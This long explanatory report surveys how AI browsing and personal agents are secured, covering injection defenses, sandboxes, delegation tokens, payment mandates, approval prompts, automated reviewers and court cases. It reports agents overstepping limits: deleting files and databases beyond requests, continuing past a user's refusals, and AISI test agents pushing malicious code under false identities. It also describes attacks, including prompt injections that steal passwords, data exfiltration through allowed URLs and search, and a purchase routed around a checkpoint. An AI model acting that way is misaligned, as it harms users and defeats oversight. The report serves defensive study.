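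Iqbal reports that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks, but this is his least certain result. The same language model wrote and judged the plans for both planners, and nobody carried out any of the steps. The model rated only the conventional plan suitable on 40 tasks, and its ratings were inconclusive for about a third of the plans. It also rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, twice the share for the conventional planner. Under INTACT, the model can't compare values in different elements, so "book the cheapest train on Friday" could fail even though each fare is on the page.

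INTACT doesn't cover a malicious first-party site, attacks that span several pages or attacks that only make the agent fail. It also trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which would normally include passengers' comments. The comment still couldn't reach the account settings, but the agent could follow a link in it without asking.

### Choosing between the three

| | Untrusted Content Masking | Prismata | INTACT |
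|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies untrusted parts | The site's owner, or a model that sees the page without its text | Models that read the page's structure from the top down | Code that records which script made each element |
| What the planning model sees | The page with placeholders | The page without content the task doesn't need | One element at a time |
| What code enforces | Answers about hidden text must have a fixed type | No clicks beyond the task | Only actions the element allows, with consent for third parties |
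| Measured cost | 1.05–1.84 times the price per task | About 1.5 times the price, with stored answers | About twice the price, and 83 seconds of planning instead of 2.5 |

The attack results can't be compared because each group used different attacks and counted success differently. Iqbal estimates that running decisions in parallel would cut INTACT's planning time to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. Prismata's models also took longer in total than the agent they protected, though some of their work can happen at the same time.

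The designs complement each other. Masking and Prismata deal with comments and reviews, which INTACT would mostly treat as the site's own. INTACT detects content from advertisers' scripts that the other two might miss. A browser could use the labels to decide what to hide and still make the model consider the rest one element at a time. Nobody has tested that combination, and it would have the combined overhead of the designs.

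All three depend on the site itself being honest. None would have stopped Comet from buying an Apple Watch at Guardio's fake Walmart shop, where the site's own content was fraudulent. Users still need a scam filter and a spending limit for sites they have never visited.

### Confining the computer

An agent that can run programs and open files also needs limits outside the browser. The usual limit is a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine. A virtual machine provides a stronger boundary than a container.

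Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explains that Gemini by default browses and runs code in small virtual machines in Google's cloud. Suppose someone asks why their electricity bill is so high. Gemini opens the supplier's website, downloads old bills and writes a script to compare them, all inside a virtual machine. If one of the bills contained malware, the malware should not be able to reach the person's laptop. Another layer checks each command before it runs, using fixed rules for simple cases and a language model for others.

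A sandbox can't undo what the agent does on other people's computers. The servers that Zenity got Gemini to delete belonged to Amazon, so no boundary around the browser would have protected them. If the agent has signed in to the person's mail from inside the virtual machine, a prompt injection can still get it to send messages.

The sandbox can also have holes, as the Meta Muse break-in showed.

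### Keeping passwords away from the model

A model can't reveal a password it has never received. Chrome's password manager can fill in a login form after the user agrees, without showing the model the password. Muse's substitute tokens served the same purpose. A stolen token is useless if only a program outside the agent's reach can exchange it for the real password.

Keeping a password out of the model's input at login protects it at that step, but an agent that can open the wrong website may still get it there. SC Media reports that Zenity used Comet to steal all the passwords in a user's 1Password account and change the master password. Even with that protection at login, Comet could still have read the passwords by opening the password manager as the user would.

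Codes sent by email have a similar weakness. Zenity got the Claude extension to log in to accounts that required a temporary code as well as a password. The extension waited for the code to arrive in the mailbox, which it could read. The code adds little protection if the same agent can also use the password. An agent that reads mail should therefore not be able to reset passwords or read login codes, but the mailbox doesn't separate those messages from the rest.

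Hiding credentials also does not stop the attack in which Trail of Bits signed the user in to the attacker's account, because the attacker supplied that login.

### How data leaks through an allowed address

Outbound traffic control restricts which addresses an agent may send data to, or what data it may send. It is useful because most data thefts require sending the data out, however the attack began. Blocking unknown sites is a reasonable start, but stolen data can also leave through an allowed site.

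A hijacked agent can leak data through the web addresses it visits. If it adds the user's city to the end of an address, the site's owner can read it in the server's records, even if the page doesn't exist. Trail of Bits found that restricting agents to approved sites such as Wikipedia didn't prevent leaks. The agent could put the data in front of the site's name, as if it were a section of Wikipedia. Before requesting a page, the browser looks up the whole name in the internet's directory, and anyone who can observe unencrypted lookups can read the data.

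The researchers also sent data out through Google Search. The agent searched for the stolen data together with very rare words, and the attacker watched for those words in a tool Google provides to site owners. Blocking Google Search would stop this but make the agent much less useful.

When the model in Chrome writes a web address itself, Chrome applies a fixed check that lets it open only known, public addresses. An address with the user's city added would normally fail. OpenAI's Safe Url instead checks what ChatGPT is about to send for private information from the conversation.

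Each approach has a gap. Even if the agent opens only addresses on the list, an attacker can learn private data from which ones it opens. If he owns a site with 1,000 public pages, he can number them from 000 to 999, so that each page the agent opens reveals three digits. Six visits would be enough for a 16-digit card number. Chrome's limits on which sites a task may involve should help, because the attacker's site would have nothing to do with booking a train.

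A system that looks for private information has to recognise it, so LayerX got past Comet's check in the CometJacking attack by having the assistant encode the data first. Neither approach helps if the agent posts the information as a comment on a site the task requires, since other people are meant to read comments.

### Rules in the user's own words

The right limits depend on the person. Someone may want their agent to write to colleagues freely but never send attachments outside the company, and a browser maker can't know that in advance.

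IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, lets users state such rules in plain English. A language model translates them into fixed rules before the agent starts work. The agent runs in an isolated environment. Separate code checks each action against the rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user.

The weak point is translating the user's instructions into rules. "Don't send money to strangers" could mean people who aren't in the user's address book, or payees the user has never paid before. Either rule would allow a payment to the plumber with the hacked account if the rule checks only the name and only his account number has changed. A user who can't read the rules may discover the misunderstanding only after a payment. IronCurtain could reduce this risk by showing examples of what a rule would allow, but the user would have to think of the case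 that matters.

### When several layers help

Companies often defend imperfect protections by saying that an attacker has to get through all of them. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get through. But if all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

In real systems, the layers of defence are only partly independent. Chrome's planner and its injection classifier both read the page, so one well-written text might deceive both. The critic doesn't read the page, and the check on web addresses isn't a language model, so these two are more likely to stop an attack that the others missed. Muse's layers were less independent than they looked, because an attacker who controlled the virtual machine controlled several of them.

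## How can a website know what the person allowed the agent to do?

Chrome's layers and designs such as CaMeL restrict the agent on the user's side of the connection, where a website can't check them. When the agent pays the plumber, the bank receives the person's session cookie. The cookie identifies the account, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using it, or that the person asked for only one payment. If an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it pay someone else, the bank receives the same cookie.

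### An agent that broke its maker's rules

Token, a security company, tells its customers that an AI agent needs its own identity, access that fits its job and an activity record separate from any person's. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, November 2026), the company describes building an agent that broke all three rules by default. The agent, Rehearsal, answers questions about Token's platform by operating it. It runs in the user's browser tab and opens pages, sets filters and fills in forms. Token's server could not distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, and the agent could reach everything the user could.

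Token closed these gaps by changing both the agent and the platform. Rehearsal now identifies itself to the platform, which dims and locks the screen while the agent works. Token records every action, including blocked ones. Rehearsal can read dashboards but not change them, it leaves secret fields empty, and it can't save anything without the user's approval.

These fixes worked because Token controlled both sides. An outside agent working in a company's customer database has no agreed way to identify itself, and nobody has told it which fields are secret or which button deletes a record.

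### Delegating without lending the login

The web already has a standard, OAuth 2.0, for sharing part of an account. For example, a person can let a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline without giving the service their airline password. The service receives a token, a piece of data that grants this limited access, and can keep using it while the person is offline. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth 2.0, adds an ID token with information about the person.

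*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both standards to agents. A website could then verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. The proposal relies on digital signatures, which are numbers calculated from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the document.

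For the plumber's invoice, delegation could work like this:

1. The person signs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token for them.
2. They register the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can include a unique identifier and a description of what it can and can't do.
3. The person signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and lists the permitted actions, the limits and the time when the permission expires.
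4. The agent presents the delegation token to the bank. The bank checks the signature and the two other tokens, then compares the agent's request with the limits.
5. If the person changes their mind, they revoke the permission. The delegation token can contain an address where the bank checks for this.

A website has to check separately whether a token has been revoked, because the token's signature stays mathematically valid after the person withdraws permission. A bank that checked only once a day could accept a revoked token for almost a day, so a short expiry time also helps. Neither measure reverses a payment the bank has already made.

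The tokens can also include information about an agent's weaknesses. South and colleagues imagine an agent that can't process video. It logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials, receives every record, including a specialist's video assessment, and produces a diagnosis from the text alone. If a token had included this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

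Defining the permitted actions is harder than signing them. "Pay the plumber" describes a task, and the bank's software can't easily determine which requests are part of that task. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing the limits on resources, such as particular folders or web addresses, because ordinary code can check those reliably. They suggest that a language model translate the user's plain-language instructions into such rules, as IronCurtain does, and that the user review the result.

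### What the current standards cover

The standards now under development each cover part of this. Web Bot Auth, a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent sign its requests so that a website can verify which agent sent them. But according to The Hacker News, the draft doesn't cover delegation, so the signature gives the website no information about the person the agent works for.

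The browser could supply some of the missing information, since its own software starts the agent. But neither Chrome nor Edge describes a way to tell the website that an agent is acting. WebMCP, which lets a site offer tools to agents, doesn't by itself reduce the agent's access, because the tools run in the user's session with the user's rights.

Payment schemes can be more specific because a payment has a definite payee and sum. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents check out. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission in a signed mandate. The mandate includes a fingerprint of the transaction's contents, so it won't match a different transaction. It is tied to a particular key, which makes a stolen copy less useful. AP2 returns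 a receipt afterwards.

### One plumber, at most $200

Suppose the person's bank accepts a mandate for one payee and one maximum sum. Before the agent starts, the person signs a mandate that lets this agent make one payment of up to $200 to the account they used for the plumber last time. The mandate expires on Friday.

The agent reads the invoice and asks the bank to pay $180. The bank checks the signature and confirms that the account matches, the sum is within the limit, and the mandate hasn't expired or been used or revoked. Then it makes the payment and marks the mandate as used.

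If an attacker has put his own account number on the invoice, the bank refuses the payment even if he has completely deceived the agent. The bank would have accepted the payment if it had checked only the session cookie.

To enforce the limit on use, the bank has to mark each mandate as used. Otherwise, a dishonest payee could submit the same $200 mandate ten times and collect $2,000. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 to prevent such replays.

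Requests that arrive at the same moment cause a similar problem. Suppose a mandate allows $500 a month, the agent has spent $400, and two requests for $80 each arrive together. If the bank checks both before recording either, it finds $100 available each time and approves both, bringing the month's total to $560. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money in a single indivisible step before the agent receives permission to spend it. Only $20 would then be left for the second request.

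### A valid signature on a bad payment

A valid signature proves that someone with the person's key gave permission, but not that the agent understood the situation or that nobody deceived it. If a dishonest plumber raises a bill from $120 to $190, the payment still fits a mandate that allows $190.

New payees are a bigger problem. If the person has never paid this plumber, the agent may copy the account number from the invoice into the mandate for the person to sign. If an attacker has altered the invoice, the mandate then contains the attacker's account number and passes every check at the bank. The signature can make matters worse for the person, who now has to explain why they authorised a payment to a thief.

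Broad mandates offer less protection for the same reason. Permission to buy an Apple Watch from any shop for up to $400 would have covered a purchase from Guardio's fake Walmart. A payment mandate also doesn't limit the agent's other access, so the attacker's paragraph could still lead the agent to forward the bank's messages.

If the person's signing key is on the machine where the agent runs, an attacker who breaks in, as NebuSec did with Muse, could sign his own mandates. Keeping the key on a separate device, such as a phone that shows the payee and the amount before signing, would be safer, provided the person reads the screen.

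### When the customer is the attacker

Delegation tokens help a website serve honest users, but dishonest users can sign valid tokens too. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested what happens when a malicious user attacks a website through an agent. The agent in this October study works for the attacker, so the attack doesn't involve prompt injection.

The researchers collected 44 known vulnerabilities from 12 families of web software, including WordPress and the online shop program PrestaShop. They built interfaces for agents to use each application, designing them around ordinary tasks without consulting the vulnerability reports. They then tried each attack on the original website, through a script that called the new interface, and through an agent given the attack as instructions. Separate checks tested whether the attack had changed or exposed protected data.

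With one tool for each ordinary workflow, 40 of the 44 vulnerabilities (91%) remained exploitable through Claude Code. The script exploited the same 40, so Claude Code blocked none of the attacks that the interface allowed. OpenAI's Codex also exploited 40, and Grok Build exploited 38. Grok Build's two failures came from malformed or abandoned calls, not refusals.

The design of the interface made far more difference than the choice of agent.

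| Interface (tested with Claude Code) | Vulnerabilities still exploitable | Ordinary workflows supported | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool for each documented operation | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| One tool for each workflow | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| One tool for plain-language queries | 39% | 46% | 41% |

The query interface was safest partly because it could do less. But even on the 21 workflows that all three interfaces supported, it left only 9 of 17 vulnerabilities exploitable, compared with 16 and 15 for the others. A model on the server turned each query into fields of a fixed type, such as a number or a date, and discarded the rest, which often removed the text that the attack needed.

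In one case, the agent made the attack easier. A flaw in a practice application let customers get a refund without returning the item. The attacker's instructions covered only the last step, but the agent looked up the order and started the return on its own. When the researchers sent the last step alone, the refund failed.

The 91% is not an estimate for real websites, because Yang and Hu chose the vulnerabilities and built the interfaces. They also didn't test agents that operate web pages through a browser. Still, the results give website owners a good reason not to rely on an agent's safety training. A signed token can show that a customer asked for a refund, but the shop has to check whether the customer is entitled to one.

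### The costs of identification

Making agents identify themselves puts people's privacy at risk. OpenID Connect generally relies on a central provider to issue and validate tokens. A provider that validates a token for a person's bank, clinic and trade union could record that the person uses all three. As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which let the user disclose only the facts a website needs. These credentials need more work to handle matters such as revocation at scale, so the researchers expect a mix of the two approaches to be most practical.

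The token can also reveal too much. A summary of the agent's goal may help a website direct the agent to the right page, but a shop that learns the customer will pay up to $200 has little reason to charge less. A spending limit is therefore safer with the bank than with the seller.

Identifying agents also makes them easier to exclude. An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, the text in which a browser normally gives its name and version. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that a string identifying Perplexity's assistant would have let Amazon block it. Shops that earn money from advertising have a motive to block agents. Perplexity claims that Amazon objects because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Websites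 might also accept only agents from large companies, which would shut out someone running OpenClaw at home.

Anonymity can also get an agent blocked, because a site that can't tell a customer's agent from a spam program may block both. South and colleagues argue that social networks for humans could admit agents that act for verified people. Identification would therefore help or hurt an agent depending on whether the site's operator wants agents there.

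### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Comet used it anyway, and Amazon sued in November 2025. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet's activity as Google Chrome's. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string.

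Amazon objected that the agent lacked Amazon's own permission, so a signed delegation token showing the customer's permission would not have settled this dispute. In March 2026, a federal judge in California accepted Amazon's argument for the time being and barred the agent from Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

On appeal, Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the access because Perplexity's servers directed the agent, which acts far more independently than an ordinary browser. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined.

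The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Smith's opinion adopts the EFF brief's description of the technology, in which only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed it. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals. It considered Amazon's evidence of security risks weak because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

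The court ruled on who had accessed the computers, based on the evidence then available. It did not decide that a user's permission overrides a website's objection, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable if it exercised more control over the agent. It also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it blocked Meta's Muse with a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have agreed to (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon says shopping agents should "operate openly", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself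 and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported the latest ruling, in which the judge dropped parts of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon may now try to prove those claims, but the judge has not decided whether they are true.

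Amazon's case against Perplexity has not yet settled whether a customer's permission is enough when the website objects. Amazon lost its ban under hacking law because the appeals court treated the customer, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed the store. The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent, and a customer who sends one may be breaking their agreement with Amazon.

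## Can the person supervise the agent by approving its actions?

A signed mandate protects the customer only if they read it before signing. Many personal agents also rely on their user to read before approving, because they ask for confirmation before sending a payment or a message. The user may have information that no filter has, such as whether the plumber really changed banks. But this helps only if the request contains the relevant facts and the user reads it.

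Instead of approving each action, the person can approve a plan before the agent starts, watch it work in an open tab, set limits in advance or read a log afterwards. For the plumber's invoice, approving a plan would take one decision, but the plan could not include the account number because the agent would not have read the invoice yet. Someone watching the tab could see the number on the payment form, but someone reading the log would see it only after the money had gone.

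Software outside the model also has to enforce supervision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". Because her instruction was only more text in the model's input, the agent was able to start deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

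### What each safeguard costs in autonomy

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a conference that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. It includes a table of web agent designs, each of which adds a safeguard to the previous one.

| Design | Example in early 2025 | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No security measures | Convergence's Proxy | Nothing |
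| A classifier flags possible prompt injections | Anthropic's computer use, OpenAI's Operator | Little or nothing |
| The agent also asks before consequential actions, such as sending email | Operator | Answer the requests |
| The agent also needs an active tab on consequential sites, such as banks | Operator | Watch it work |

The table draws on a post by Sayash Kapoor, who contributed to the report. He found that a single email could make Proxy summarise all of a user's mail and send it to an attacker. The table ranks the designs but has no measurements, so it doesn't show how much safety each safeguard adds.

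Chrome's auto browse uses a prompt-injection classifier and also asks the user for confirmations. ChatGPT's cloud browser also pauses for confirmations, but doesn't depend on the user watching constantly. Anthropic is replacing many approval requests with an automated reviewer, an option not included in the table.

Watching an agent is tiring and may not reveal an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who oversaw agents were better at avoiding manipulative web pages, but had narrower attention and a higher mental load. It also cites a study that found people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

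### How people respond to repeated requests

Browsers and phones have asked people for permission for many years. According to Hossain and colleagues, a 2012 study found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. A 2010 experiment found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, a 2013 study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

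The best data on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

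Telling correct approvals from habitual ones requires knowing which requests the user should have refused. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work while a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

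Nearly all of the testers therefore approved something they should have refused, and the decline suggests that repetition made them less attentive. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people doing real work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated reviewer the default, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they spotted an attack.

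Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, with some cases having both problems.

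*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that learned its user's preferences from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

People outside the software industry did better in a short test with plain-language requests. Yan had 34 of them approve or deny every action in a simulated day. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond it. Participants approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the others. They were clearly reading the requests, since 88% let the agent call the airport but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The 40% isn't an error rate, because a person may reasonably welcome an extra phone call. The test's 18 requests are too few to show how people respond after 50.

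Another 35 people set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked 40% of such actions, compared with 60% for the people who were asked to approve each action, yet felt no less in control. Yan's study doesn't establish why, but people may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything dangerous.

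### Why a careful reader can still approve the wrong thing

The person may be approving a request written by a deceived model. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can present harmful steps as help with the user's own task. Suppose a hostile comment on the train-booking page persuades the agent that it must change the account's email address to complete the booking. If the agent words the request, it may ask to "update your contact details for the booking", and the person agrees because they want the train.

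The harm may also be in data the person can't see. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

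Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. In an example from François and colleagues, a banking agent checks balances, saves payment templates and sets up automatic payment rules. Each step looks routine, but together they let the agent make three transfers of $9,999 at 3 a.m. instead of one $30,000 transfer that would have raised an alarm. Someone who approved each step separately might never see the combined effect.

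Even a correct decision doesn't help if the agent then does something else, so the harness has to carry out exactly the action the person approved and ask again if any detail changes.

### The order that Amazon's assistant placed

Zenity's attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser got an Amazon purchase past a checkpoint without anyone approving it. Atlas couldn't complete the order itself, so it had Rufus, Amazon's assistant, place it.

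OpenAI's safeguard covered the purchase button, but a chat message to Rufus had the same effect as clicking it. A list of dangerous buttons can't cover every assistant a website might add. SecurityWeek reports that there is no easy patch, because the attack uses the browser's basic ability to read pages and act across signed-in sites.

Even without an attacker's help, an agent can look for a way around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the boundary they had tried to set.

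The checkpoint would work better where the order takes effect. If the shop asked the customer directly, or the bank required a payment mandate, it would not matter whether Atlas or Rufus had placed the order.

### Asking less often

An agent can ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or affects other people. In Yan's study, a model screened the actions for a third group of 44 people. It allowed eight of the 18 actions automatically and sent people the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. They blocked those seven 54% of the time, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action themselves. The model saved people work, but there is no sign that it improved their decisions.

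Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue is only part of the problem. The timing of requests also affects convenience. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking 48 participants for confirmation during a long task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of them preferred it. This result doesn't show whether such timing helps people resist attacks.

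### Putting the right facts in the request

Trusted code, rather than the model, can write the approval request. Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which data went into each file. In the auditor example, the request shows the user's restriction word for word, the names of the file and recipient, and a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind that note.

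The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
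| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

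Better approval requests also take longer to answer. Someone who answered 50 a day would spend about 28 minutes on the most effective kind, compared with 14 on short descriptions. An agent that explains itself this fully would take too much of the person's time if it asked about every click.

Even exact details may not tell the person enough if they give a file's name but not its contents. Safe Url, OpenAI's system for checking outgoing data, can show the person the information before ChatGPT sends it. That could have revealed the invoice records to them, although a person might not read a long file to the end. OpenAI gives no figures on how often people refuse to send the data.

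The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with a small Llama model as the agent, this cut runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the agent completed 100 ordinary tasks instead of 104. However, the monitor needs a full record of what the agent did. When part was missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps.

### Automated reviewers

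Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a review of the agent's actions by a second model. It became the default for Claude Code on individual and team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files it has read. This makes it harder for a deceived agent or a hostile page to persuade the reviewer. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, which the model then reasons about more carefully. In Anthropic's early tests, the full process mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

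The reviewer did far better than people in the experiment with planted commands, blocking 89% of them. The results on prompt injection are harder to interpret. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without the extra safeguards, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. OpenAI's comparable review mode cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer.

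For the plumber's invoice, a reviewer that isn't shown the page contents could match the agent's payment to the person's request, but it couldn't determine where the account number came from. Anthropic accepts this kind of gap in return for resistance to prompt injection, and says auto mode can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. A payment to a new account is a good reason to interrupt the person, provided the approval request shows that they have never paid this account before.

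### Delay and undo

A person can recover from a bad approval if the action is reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, recycle bins and actions carried out in stages. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests show whether the user could undo the action. These proposals are sensible, but we lack good measurements of how much harm they prevent.

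Holding a payment until the evening would give the plumber time to warn his customers about the false invoice. The delay helps only if the warning reaches the person, and a hijacked agent with control of the mailbox could hide it. Notice of a pending payment should therefore come through a channel the agent can't change, such as the bank's own app. Undoing an action afterwards works for a deleted file but not for an email that a stranger has already read.

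The person also has to notice the mistake in time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the record of an agent's steps. One of their designs helped people find errors faster but also increased people's false confidence, as Hossain and colleagues point out. For payments, the bank statement is a better check, because it shows where the money went even if the agent misunderstood what it was doing.

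## Can the person trust an agent that nobody has hijacked?

A personal agent can harm its user even if no attacker reaches it. It may do more than the user asked, or its provider may earn money by steering the user towards a particular shop. If either costs the user money, it may be unclear who has to repay them.

### Doing more than the person asked

Suppose someone asks their agent to tidy the inbox, and it permanently deletes every message over a year old, including a plumber's guarantee. The agent had permission to delete messages, and nobody deceived it. The person meant only the newsletters but didn't say so.

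Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call such actions "overeager" and measured how often agents for programmers take them. In simplified form, their definition says that an action a is overeager if

a ∉ A, and either W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅.

A is the set of actions the user authorised, explicitly or by implication. W(a) is what action a changes, R(a) is what it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as folders of access keys. A is the hardest of these to define, because people rarely list everything an agent must not do.

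In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of some important credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials.

Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped 5.4–27.7% of the time, depending on the model and product. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped 0.2–4.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which product ran it, so a well-behaved model isn't enough if the product lets it act without asking.

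These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios with a trap that a careless agent would trigger. They also tested coding rather than errands. But similar failures have happened outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased a company's main database and its backup in 2026.

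Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the request stated what the user consented to. When the researchers removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. A test that spells out the limits can therefore make an agent look more careful than it would be with a typical request.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

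Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep in a fresh test.

AISI believes the agents were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, and it can't yet say when they understood that their targets were real.

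The setting differed from a consumer product because the task was to attack a simulated network and AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, but those also happened during cybersecurity evaluations.

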